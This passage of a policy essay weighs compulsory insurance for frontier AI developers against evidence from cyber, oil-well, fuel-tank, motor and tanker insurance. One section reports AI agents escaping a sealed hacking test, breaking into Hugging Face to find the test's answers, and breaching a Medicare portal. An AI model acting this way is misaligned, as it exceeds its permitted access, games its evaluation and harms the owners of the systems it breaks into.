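The price would also go out of date quickly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a developer that renewed its policy in January would have agents capable of tasks eight times as long by the following January. Yearly renewal alone would therefore be too slow, so Weil would also have the insurer reassess a developer after events such as a major training run or the discovery of abilities that earlier evaluations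 had missed, but not after ordinary updates. The insurer should reassess a developer before it releases a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

### Pricing without a record of losses

CSIS doubts that insurers know enough yet to price AI risks. Its argument rests on nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982 for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied them to generative AI in 2025 and found that the technology failed three, had significant trouble with five and passed one.

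According to CSIS's fullest account, the three failures concern the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and what insurers can find out about their customers. (Its summary lists the frequency of losses instead of the average.) One defective model could cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day. Individual losses have ranged from the C$812 that a chatbot's invented refund policy cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That range exaggerates the problem, since the settlement was about copyright, not a malfunctioning model.

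These failures are more serious for insurers of the many businesses that use AI than for the insurer of a single developer. A policy limit caps what the insurer can lose on that developer. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers could not evaluate the strongest models because developers restricted access to them and public tests had become too easy. But a developer's own insurer could refuse to sell cover without access to its models.

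An insurer could still face many losses at once if it also sells cyber or general liability policies. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues. An insurer that covered one of those companies and thousands of its customers might have to pay on all of those policies because of a single defect.

Weil replies that insurers have never waited for a record of losses. They insured satellite launches before there was a history of failures, sold cyber policies while data on breaches was still coming in, and formed pools in 1957 to cover nuclear reactors that had never melted down. In Weil's view, an insurer can cover a catastrophe without knowing its exact probability, as long as it can set a price at which it is willing to sell cover, and that price can be high when the evidence is weak.

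Trout found evidence that nuclear insurers priced the risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected about one serious accident in every 400 years of operating a reactor. The latest government-commissioned report at the time had put the figure at one in 20,000 years, a risk 50 times lower. A 1992 study of actual incidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. The insurers also inspected each plant and charged more for the ones they rated riskier, and their ratings broadly agreed with the nuclear regulator's reports.

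Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before September 2001, American insurers typically covered it under ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. During the Covid-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had planned for epidemics, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses.

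Trout concludes that insurers price a catastrophe reasonably well when they know they are covering it, even if they are very unsure how likely it is. Trout generalises from four industries, one of which, life insurance, had long records of deaths to work from. The conclusion still suggests that a law requiring insurance should name the AI catastrophes that policies must cover and make insurers work through detailed scenarios, so that they do not cover such events without charging for them, as they once did with terrorism.

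### What happened in cyber insurance

The most discouraging precedent is cyber insurance, which covers companies against hacking and data breaches. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurance became a large business without making computer systems much more secure, and they expect the same of AI insurance.

The cyber insurance market grew quickly after California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to disclose breaches of personal information. Customers sued, and companies bought insurance to pay for the lawsuits. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. The department hoped insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and offer discounts to companies that took them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers.

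Insurers instead relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Finding such gaps required expensive technical inspections, which insurers competing for new customers did not want to pay for. Most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so better security barely lowered a company's premium.

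Insurers learned less from claims than they had hoped, because many companies kept incidents quiet and hackers changed their methods. Insurers also sometimes avoided collecting details that lawyers suing the policyholder might obtain. Trout describes cases in which lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company. This made it harder to prove that the company had been careless, but also harder for the company to fix the fault.

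Other kinds of insurance have similar problems. Studies that Trout cites found that insurers of company directors often did little to prevent misconduct, and that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly taught employers how to avoid being sued. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), which Trout also cites, Abraham and Schwarcz give one reason competition discourages prevention. If an insurer pays to make its customers safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer those customers a lower premium.

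Trout defends the cyber insurers' pricing, at least on average. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, but American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims and related costs. Claims then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, when criminals exploited the sudden move to working from home. Schwarcz and Wolff, however, describe a ransomware surge that surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, which would mean it started before the pandemic. Trout also acknowledges that insurers' profits partly reflect exclusions and low limits for the worst cyberattacks, so they are weak evidence that insurers can price a catastrophe.

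The better reply is that cyber insurers have improved. Trout reports that they now scan customers' systems continuously and commonly require protections such as multi-factor authentication. An insurer that cannot work out the right discount for a precaution can still refuse to cover companies that don't take it. If the law required AI developers to be insured, a refusal could stop a developer from operating. However, insurers can only require precautions they have thought of.

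Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right about most of cyber insurance's history, but a frontier developer would pay much larger premiums. At the usual rates, a business with $5 million of cyber cover pays between $2,500 and $25,000 a year, too little to fund a thorough inspection. A developer with $300 million of cover at Trout's rates would pay $18 million to $30 million. An insurer could use part of that money to hire a permanent technical team, but it is less certain that it could attract people good enough to question the developer's own researchers.

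### Claims, incidents and policies by late 2026

Underwriters have more evidence to study than they did a year ago, but most of it concerns lawsuits and near misses. CSIS cites data that the total number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. No frontier developer has yet caused an accident with damages close to the most it could pay.

The most informative near miss came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a sealed environment with their safeguards switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software containing them and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10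 of 122 safety-test runs.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). One agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). These reports help an underwriter see how containment fails, but they are little help in estimating how much a serious failure would cost, and the test results do not show how likely an accident is in normal use. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish, so a developer that published none could look safer.

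Insurers have been removing AI from ordinary policies. More than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and CSIS reports that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover because someone suing it alleged that AI was used. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most policyholders had not checked theirs.

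Many older policies neither include nor exclude AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 this "silent" cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, and insurers had not charged for it. Nobody knows how courts will interpret all of these policies. Most cyber policies require a human intruder or malicious code deployed by a human, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. The agents that broke into Hugging Face do not clearly fit either description, and Hugging Face has not disclosed a claim. Cyber insurers had started to revise their policies by August (Claims Journal, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, 2026).

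A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered insurance that pays when a customer's model performs below an agreed standard. Armilla covers errors and invented answers up to $25 million, and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offers up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in late 2025, which would pay at most 0.15% of the losses from a $200 billion accident.

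Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that cyber insurance also began with tiny policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right about the size of the market, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and the largest AI policies would still have to grow enormously to cover a meaningful share of the losses from a catastrophe. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, several of whom work for companies that would sell AI cover, believe that businesses could buy billions of dollars of it by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

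### Two kinds of insurance mandate

Trout's 2025 article sets out two steps for judging whether insurance would make an industry safer. The first is to find out why companies take too little care without insurance. The second is to ask whether insurers would have the ability and incentive to correct this, despite the moral hazard that insurance creates.

Like Shavell, Trout expects insurance to add little for accidents that hurt a company's own customers. Trout sees the most room for improvement in rare catastrophes that would mainly harm strangers, where the company may also be unable to pay the damages, overconfident or afraid of falling behind competitors.

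Whether insurers reduce risk depends on the kind of customer, risk, insurer and market. Large policies get extra attention, and Trout finds that specialised insurers prevent losses better than general ones. Mutual insurers, which belong to the companies they insure, have the best record. A single insurer for the whole industry can also fund safety research without losing customers to a rival. Trout's framework classifies cases from other industries and does not measure how much safer any developer would become.

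Trout uses it to compare two possible laws.

| | Broad, shallow and permissive mandate | Narrow, deep and restrictive mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, including small accidents to customers | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude, for example, biological weapons or infrastructure failure |
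| Who may provide cover | Almost any insurer, including captives | Highly rated insurers, but no pure captives |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects several insurers to compete for customers, exclude the worst risks and wait for claims before studying the rest. Businesses would have clearer policies, but developers would have little new reason to prevent a catastrophe. Under the narrow mandate, an insurer's first claim might be for $2 billion, so it would have to study how accidents could happen before any did. Trout doubts that the ordinary market would sell much more than $500 million of this cover, so developers would have to form a mutual insurer, or the government would have to make insurance companies supply the cover jointly.

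The narrow mandate is clearly the better of the two for preventing catastrophes, but a $2 billion policy would barely change a large developer's finances. If the annual chance of a total loss were 1%, the fair premium would be $20 million. Halving that chance would save the developer $10 million a year in premiums, far less than the $400 million precaution in the running example, so most of the improvement in safety would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions.

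A single insurer also has a drawback under negligence law. Courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. If the insurer helped one developer adopt a much better safeguard, the others might look careless for not having it, and the insurer would have to pay the claims against them. Trout thinks this is a reason for strict liability, under which a higher industry standard would not create new claims.

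Trout would bar pure captives, insurers that cover only the company that owns them. If a developer with $50 billion puts $2 billion into a captive, the group still has $50 billion in total, so victims can collect no more than before. The premium also stays within the company, so nobody outside has a reason to check the developer's safety. Trout adds that the richest developers would use captives, leaving smaller ones with very high prices or no cover at all. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored using captives.

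A complete ban on captives may go further than necessary. Captives often buy reinsurance, and a reinsurer that took on most of the risk would have the same reason as an ordinary insurer to examine the developer. The law could let a captive issue the policy but count only the cover it passed on to unrelated companies toward the insurance requirement.

### When the insurer cannot pay

An insurer can also be judgment-proof. It can lose no more than its own capital, however much it has promised to pay, so it does not need to charge for losses beyond that amount.

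In the running example, the developer needs $150 billion of cover above its $50 billion solvency limit. At a 1% annual chance of the accident, the fair premium is $1.5 billion a year. If an insurer with only $20 billion sold the full cover, it would expect to pay out just $0.2 billion a year, so it could undercut any insurer able to pay the full amount. A developer that cared only about meeting the legal requirement would choose the cheaper policy.

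The developer would also have less incentive to take care. The $0.4 billion precaution, which halves the chance of the accident, would save this insurer $0.1 billion a year instead of $0.75 billion. Even if the insurer passed on the entire saving, the developer would gain only $0.35 billion, including the reduction in its own losses, so it would decline the precaution.

Limiting the damage would earn the developer no discount. If the developer kept the harm to $100 billion instead of $200 billion, the insurer would owe $50 billion instead of $150 billion, but it would lose its $20 billion either way.

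Regulators already require insurers to hold capital against what they might have to pay, and can take over an insurer that runs short. Trout would also accept only insurers with a high financial rating. These rules would prevent an insurer from selling $150 billion of cover that it could not pay out, but they would not make the premium reflect losses above the amount of cover insurers can supply. An insurer that sold $20 billion of cover, and could pay it, would have no financial reason to care whether the accident cost $100 billion or $200 billion.

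Weil proposes to address such losses by making insurers disclose their risk assessments and holding them liable for false ones, while public officials monitor the extreme risks directly. Insurers already file their prices and policy wording with state regulators, so Weil sees disclosure as an extension of normal practice.

The duty to disclose seems more useful than the liability. If a catastrophe had already bankrupted the insurer, a further claim for a false assessment would be worth nothing. It would also be hard to prove an estimate false, because an insurer that put the annual chance of a disaster at 0.1% might have been right even if the disaster happened the next month. Liability would work better for facts that someone could check beforehand, such as a failed safety test that the insurer left out of its report. Regulators would have to look for these omissions while the insurer still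 had money to lose.

Weil also argues that the same precautions often prevent both insurable and uninsurable harm. Better security against theft of the weights, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of agents would all help prevent both. The Hugging Face breach supports this, because the same containment failure could have done much more harm with a more dangerous model. This is less true of measures that only limit the size of a catastrophe, as the $100 billion example showed.

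### Insurers compared with auditors whom developers pay

Several proposed laws would have private auditors check developers' safety. Under most of them, the government would license the auditors, but each developer would choose and pay its own. Weil expects developers to favour lenient auditors, and compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling risky mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that gave those securities good ratings.

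Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products and takes its fees from their manufacturers, is the obvious counterexample. Fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894 because they paid for fires caused by faulty wiring. Weil thinks UL still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it could hurt, so manufacturers want a safety mark that buyers trust. A frontier developer's customers have less reason to insist on a strict audit if most of the danger is to other people.

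AI auditing is also new, and its quality is uncertain. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms in Britain offer some form of AI assurance, and say that few if any have accreditation from the national body that checks such firms. These firms lose some reputation if they approve a dangerous system but do not pay for the damage.

Developers would choose and pay both their auditors and their insurers, but an insurer has more to lose from a mistake. For example, an auditor and an insurer might each earn $5 million a year from the same developer, whose policy pays up to $2 billion. If both ignore a fault that adds half a percentage point to the annual chance of a full payout, the insurer's expected claims rise by $10 million a year, twice what it earns, while the auditor keeps its fee unless someone discovers the mistake.

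The insurer has little more reason than the auditor to be strict about the rarest disasters. A fault with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of causing $5 trillion of harm would cost the public an expected $500 million a year. The insurer's expected cost would be $200,000 a year, so it could ignore the fault rather than risk losing a $5 million customer by complaining.

CSIS favors auditors and wants governments to license them, though partly so that insurers can use their findings. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this licensing model, sponsored the CSIS paper. Weil's case against auditors is also incomplete, because it relies on the example of rating agencies and offers no evidence about AI auditors. For years, most cyber insurers did not inspect their customers properly, even though they too had their own money at stake.

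Auditors may be most useful when insurers hire them. If the developer's insurer chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would have no reason to please the developer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company already requires its customers to pass quarterly tests by outside firms. The law could also require the auditor to send its full report to the government, including any dangers too large for the policy to cover.

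## What compulsory cover did in other industries

No frontier developer has had to insure against a catastrophe, so evidence on the effects of a requirement comes from oil drilling, petrol stations, driving and shipping. In those fields, researchers could count how many companies left the market when they had to buy cover, and check whether the ones that stayed had fewer accidents.

### Dangerous work in companies with little to lose

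A company that faces more liability can take more care, or it can arrange to own less. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs that American companies had done the latter. They studied hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which make people ill many years after exposure. That delay gives a company time to move the dangerous step of its production into a small separate firm, which can close before the workers sue. In a book chapter on the same subject, Ringleb and Wiggins argue that changes in liability rules in the early 1970s gave companies a reason to do this.

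*The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) used a regression to study the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980. It measured how hazardous an industry was by how often its workers encountered proven or suspected carcinogens. It found that more hazardous industries attracted small firms at a much higher rate after liability rose.

Ringleb and Wiggins think large companies were shedding their most dangerous tasks. Another explanation, from Van 't Veld and colleagues, is that a small firm can escape large claims through bankruptcy, so it has lower costs than a rich competitor and can undercut it. Small firms would then multiply even if no large company split up. A 1992 study of the same data by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb found more direct evidence of companies splitting up, so both explanations may be partly right.

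This research is weak because hazardous industries differ from safe ones in many ways besides liability. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, makes this criticism of all the earlier studies of the judgment-proof problem. One study, by Alberini and Austin, compared toxic releases in states with strict liability and states with negligence rules. Accidents were less likely under strict liability, except among the smallest firms. The judgment-proof model predicts this exception, but the states may have differed in other ways.

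In 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress was preparing to make oil shippers liable for far larger sums, and the shippers were unusually open about how they were responding. Van ’t Veld and colleagues collected press reports from the time. Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would send less oil to the United States in ships they owned or managed. One Texan trader offered to take ownership of refiners' oil while it was at sea, and the liability with it, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Some shipping companies prepared to put each of their tankers into a separate company. The share of tankers in American trade that belonged to single-ship companies rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991. Much of that rise may have had other causes, because the law passed only in August 1990.

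In the model of van 't Veld and colleagues, liability favours large firms over small ones if safety is much cheaper at scale. Specifically, when a firm doubles in size and spends the same amount on safety per unit of output, its accident rate per unit must fall by at least half. Training a frontier model may well meet this condition, because a developer that fixes a fault once has fixed it for every customer. Operating a frontier model is different, because a developer could license its agents to a thinly financed company that runs them for electricity grids or hospitals, and that company would face the lawsuits first. An insurance requirement that applied only to the developer could miss this arrangement.

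### Texas oil wells

When an oil well stops producing, its operator should plug it with cement, because oil and salt water can otherwise leak into groundwater. If the operator goes out of business without doing so, it leaves an orphan well for the state to plug.

In 2001 Texas had 5,302 oil and gas producers, most of them with revenue below $1 million. Boomhower found that the smallest firms, which together accounted for a fifth of production, left almost all the orphan wells and committed 95% of the rule violations. They also had about 40% of the blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well. Fines had little effect on companies like these. Texas imposed $5.2 million of penalties on the industry in 2001 and 2002 but collected only $1.7 million. Penalties usually went unpaid because the company had closed and had no assets.

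Texas introduced a bond requirement in 1991, but companies with a clean record could pay $100 a year instead, and companies chose that option in 76% of licence renewals. A 2001 law extended the requirement to every producer. An operator with up to 10 wells could meet it with a $25,000 bond, and one with 100 or more wells needed $250,000. Almost all operators bought the bond from an insurer or bank. The usual price was 1% to 2.5% of the bond each year ($250 to $625 on a $25,000 bond), but a firm with weak finances or a poor safety record might pay 15% ($3,750).

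These surety bonds are the closest precedent for insolvency-triggered cover, because the surety bears only the environmental costs that a bankrupt operator leaves behind.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the staggered introduction of the Texas rule to measure its effects. Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended only on when the company had first applied for a licence, perhaps decades earlier, so firms that had to buy a bond in April were much like firms that could wait until November. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the bond from that of oil prices.

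The table, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, shows the share of firms that left the industry in each twelve-month period starting in March. It divides the firms into five equal groups by production.

| Size of firm | Year before | Year the rule took effect | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
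| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Boomhower estimates that the rule caused about 5% to 7% of producers to leave, after allowing for oil prices and trends. A comparison with Louisiana, which had no such change, gives 7.5%. The largest firms did not respond, presumably because they could already pay for their own clean-up and so paid very little for a bond.

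In the 2015 version of the study, the firms that left had committed 42% more rule violations per well than the firms that stayed. For 22% of the firms that left, plugging all their wells would have cost more than twice their annual revenue, compared with 9.5% of the firms that stayed. But the other 78% of the firms that left did not have plugging costs that high relative to their revenue, and some of them may have been responsible operators who found the bond too expensive. One newspaper article warned that the rule could close "thousands of honest hardworking Mom and Pop operators".

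Other companies took over about 88% of the leases, the parcels of land where the departing companies had been drilling, so most of the oil stayed in production. Among the smallest four-fifths of firms, those that stayed cut their output by about 5% once they had a bond. Renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output in the years before and after. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower thinks its harm to society may have exceeded its benefit. These reductions are the effect on a company's level of activity that the judgment-proof model predicts.

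### How much safer Texas became

Departing firms left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about three afterwards. Fewer firms were leaving by then, but the number of orphan wells for each lease they had operated also fell, from about 0.08 to 0.025. The share of departing firms that left any orphan wells, about 8% before the rule, fell by 4.6 percentage points more in Texas than in Louisiana.

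Violations of water-protection rules fell by 22% to 24%. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that the drop came from small drillers, while violations by large drillers hardly changed. This supports Boomhower's explanation, because a general tightening of enforcement would probably have affected large drillers too.

The result for blowouts is less convincing. Blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69%, or by 51% compared with Louisiana. But the small firms that produced a fifth of output had only about 40% of the blowouts. Even if those firms had stopped having blowouts, the total could not have fallen by much more than 40%, so something besides the bonds probably contributed to the drop. Boomhower found no likely explanation in the other Texas regulations of 2001 and 2002, but acknowledges that comparing incidents before and after the law cannot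 rule out every other cause.

The improvement could have come from careless firms leaving or from the others becoming more careful. Boomhower's 2015 estimates suggest that greater care mattered more. Violations per well fell by 19% among all firms and by 16% among firms that stayed throughout, although these figures are imprecise. Minimum capital rules for American insurers seem to have worked differently. Using evidence from the 1970s, *Solvency Regulation* found that the rules reduced insolvencies only by keeping small, risky insurers out of the market. Insurers that did enter failed as often as before. The contrast fits Shavell's argument that an asset requirement determines who may take part, while an insurance requirement can also change how participants behave.

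The bonds had these effects even though they were small. Boomhower estimates that an orphan well does an average of about $120,000 of damage, mostly to groundwater, so a $25,000 bond for ten wells would pay for only 2% of the harm if the operator abandoned all ten. But the bond only had to be large enough to make abandoning wells unprofitable. Plugging cost operators about $2 a foot, or $6,600 for an average well. An operator that abandoned three wells would save about $20,000, but its surety could lose up to $25,000 and then pursue the operator for the money.

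A policy much smaller than the harm would work less well for an AI accident than for abandoned wells. An operator that abandons its wells is certain to cost the surety money, but a developer that skips a precaution makes an accident only slightly more likely. If the policy is small, skipping the precaution adds little to what the insurer expects to pay.

Bonds that cover large numbers of wells have also fallen far behind the cost of plugging them. An operator with 100 wells needs only $2,500 of bond for each, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*. The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts typical plugging costs at $20,000 to $180,000 a well. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* describes large oil companies selling ageing wells to a series of ever smaller ones, until the last owner goes bankrupt.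 Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman's *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* confirms the pattern across the United States. Wells that earn little are especially likely to pass to companies that also earn little, and after a sale an owner is less likely to plug them.

Frontier developers could do something similar with old models. A developer might sell a small company a model that no longer earns much, along with responsibility for any harm the model causes afterwards. The insurance requirement would have to stay with the model after the sale.

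### Fuel tanks and the price of insurance

Petrol stations keep their fuel in underground tanks, which can rust and leak into drinking water. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required tank owners to show that they can pay for a leak, usually up to $1 million. Many states let owners do this through a public fund, typically financed by a fixed fee on each tank or a tax on each gallon of fuel. A station with a new double-walled tank paid as much as one with an old steel tank. In the moral hazard model, these funds had a premium responsiveness, r, close to 0.

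Private insurers based their prices on each tank's age, construction and equipment, so economists could compare the two systems. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) found that leaks declined in seven states that began to require private insurance. Boomhower notes that their data were only yearly totals for each state, which do not show whether individual owners became more careful or the riskiest ones closed.

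*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used 14 years of records for individual petrol stations. Michigan's fund ran out of money and stopped accepting new claims in 1995, which forced owners to find private insurance, while neighbouring states kept their funds. The study found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%, preventing over 3,000 leaks in eight years and avoiding more than $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental harm. Insurers made it expensive to keep a tank that was likely to leak, so owners closed or replaced such tanks before they failed. Part of the fall might only reflect when leaks were reported, since owners had a reason to report old ones before the fund closed.

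Both systems covered leaks above a fairly low deductible, and owners had some form of cover before and after the change, so the study measures the effect of how insurance is priced rather than the effect of having it. It shows that insurance can reduce accidents even with a low attachment point, if r is high enough. This weakens the case for insisting on a very high attachment point where insurers can see the most important precautions.

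Insurers could easily check what made a tank risky. An owner could prove its age and material with an invoice, and replacing the tank removed most of the danger. The nearest equivalents in AI are facts such as how many customers use a model and whether its weights are public. An insurer would find it much harder to verify that a model will not deceive the people testing it.

### Drivers and moral hazard

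The best-known evidence against compulsory insurance comes from car insurance. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Many states made car insurance compulsory at different times in that period, and more drivers then bought it. They used these laws to estimate the effect of insurance on road deaths, and found that deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. They also found that no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for the accidents they cause, raised deaths by about 6%.

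The estimate assumes that the insurance laws affected road deaths only by getting more drivers insured. If states tended to pass these laws when traffic was becoming more dangerous for other reasons, the estimate would be too high. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. If the 1% of drivers who became insured had caused 1% of deaths beforehand, they would have to cause about 3% afterwards. Even if they were already twice as dangerous as other drivers, the number of deaths they caused would have to double. Moral hazard in motor insurance is probably real but smaller than the estimate implies.

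Compulsory motor insurance also weakens the incentive to drive carefully, in a way that cover triggered only by insolvency would avoid. Motor policies normally pay a victim from the first dollar. A driver with $40,000 in savings who injures someone and owes $25,000 would pay the whole sum without insurance and none with it. The insurer cannot see how fast the driver usually goes, so driving carefully does little to lower the premium right away.

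Drivers who cause accidents often keep their savings even when the damage exceeds their policy limit. Baker interviewed injury lawyers in Connecticut for *Blood Money, New Money, and the Moral Economy of Tort Law in Action* (2001) and found that they usually settled for the insurance money and left the defendant's own assets alone. In practice, the insurance protects the driver's savings as well as compensating the victim, whereas cover that pays only once a developer is insolvent would not protect the developer's assets.

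Insured motorists still have a reason to drive carefully, because they could die in an accident. The owners of an AI company are usually in no more danger from its accidents than anyone else. So if an insurer paid for developers' smaller accidents and r was low, moral hazard could be worse among developers than among drivers. The motoring evidence is a good argument against first-dollar cover for developers, but it is of little use in judging cover that starts where their own money runs out.

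### Tankers at the port entrance

An insurance requirement is harder to enforce against a foreign company, which may have no assets in the country where it does harm. The United States solved this problem for oil tankers in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Ships above 300 tons need a certificate from the Coast Guard showing that someone will pay for a spill, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. The Coast Guard can turn away or detain any ship without a certificate, whatever flag it flies. Most other maritime countries have a similar rule under an international convention, which also lets victims sue the insurer directly.

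Each American certificate covers one ship, so a shipowner gains less by putting each tanker into a separate company. A fleet of 20 tankers needs 20 certificates whether one company owns it or 20 do. Single-ship companies can still help owners escape claims above the certified amount, which can arise if the owner was grossly negligent.

The law nearly failed for lack of willing insurers. The shipowners' mutual clubs, which insured most tankers, refused to provide the guarantees because victims and the government could sue the guarantor directly, and the guarantor would have few of an insurer's normal defences. Shippers warned that oil deliveries to the United States might stop when the rule began to apply to tankers at the end of 1994. New specialist companies then offered the guarantees for an extra fee, relying on the clubs to pay most claims, and deliveries continued. The cover could therefore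 be supplied despite the clubs' refusal, though the amounts were tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe caused by AI.

Tanker spills in American waters became much rarer after 1990, but the certificates may have contributed little to the decline. The same law phased in double hulls and required spill response plans, and the *Exxon Valdez* spill had already made the industry more cautious. The tanker rules show that a government can make foreign companies carry cover, but they don't show how much safer that cover makes the companies.

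Ports can check a ship's insurance, and a government could apply a similar check to foreign AI developers through the companies they usually need to reach customers. It could forbid cloud providers, app stores and operators of critical infrastructure from offering or using a frontier model without a valid certificate of insurance. This would work best for a model that the developer runs on its own computers and sells as a service, because people can run published weights at home whether or not the developer is insured.

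### Applying the results to a few large developers

Texas provides the strongest evidence that cover above a company's own assets can change its behaviour, but only small firms there changed theirs. The largest fifth of producers already had enough money to pay and carried on as before. A rich developer that had to carry a $2 billion policy would be in the same position, except in relation to an accident that could bankrupt it, where it would resemble a small driller. The results therefore support large policies for large developers, and suggest that a modest policy would mainly affect start-ups.

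When small drillers closed, thousands of others could take over their wells. Frontier AI has only a handful of companies. If an insurance requirement drove out two or three of the poorer ones, the survivors would gain a lot of market power, though they would also be the developers best able to compensate victims. A government might accept less competition for that reason, but the evidence from Texas doesn't show whether it should.

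The sureties and tank insurers also had an easier job, because they dealt with thousands of similar wells and tanks and knew roughly what it cost to plug a well or clean up after a leaking tank. A developer's insurer would have neither advantage, so AI premiums might not reflect a developer's care as closely as tank premiums reflected a tank owner's. Even the early cyber insurers, which had thousands of customers, rarely rewarded better security.

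The hardest difference to overcome is that a government could not measure the results in the same way. Boomhower had hundreds of orphan wells to count, and Michigan had thousands of leaks. If five developers each had a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of ten years without one would be about 61%. If insurance halved each developer's risk, that chance would rise to about 78%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the requirement was working. Regulators would have to count smaller failures instead, such as models escaping from test environments and thefts of model weights, and check whether insured developers had fewer of them.

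## How much cover could be supplied, and the losses beyond it

A requirement to carry $150 billion of insurance works only if someone can pay the claims. On the AXRP podcast in 2024, Weil put the limit of existing policies at $10 billion. That would pay for about 1,000 deaths at the roughly $10 million that American regulators put on a life, or rather more at the lower sums that courts tend to award. Weil had assumed in a paper on AI liability that insurers could cover $1 trillion, and in the interview called the true limit an open question.

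Trout bases the later figure of $20 billion on the most cover that any one company seems to hold. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, pay up to a few billion dollars, and some companies hold several policies.

That ceiling is low relative to the industry's capital because the same capital has to back every other policy. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus, the capital they hold beyond what they expect to pay in claims, of about $1.1 trillion. Trout roughly estimates that the limits on all their policies add up to $30 trillion to $45 trillion. Insurers can promise 30 or 40 times their surplus because few policyholders suffer a large loss in the same year. A single $150 billion payment would use up 14% of the surplus, and insurers would still owe money for that year's hurricanes and fires.

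The $20 billion is also an upper limit on what insurers could pay, and no one has offered an AI developer that much cover. Trout expects that insurers will not supply much more than $500 million.

### How much cover it takes to change a decision

When an accident does more harm than the developer and its insurer can pay, a precaution that lowers its probability by d saves the developer:

d × (A + r × C)

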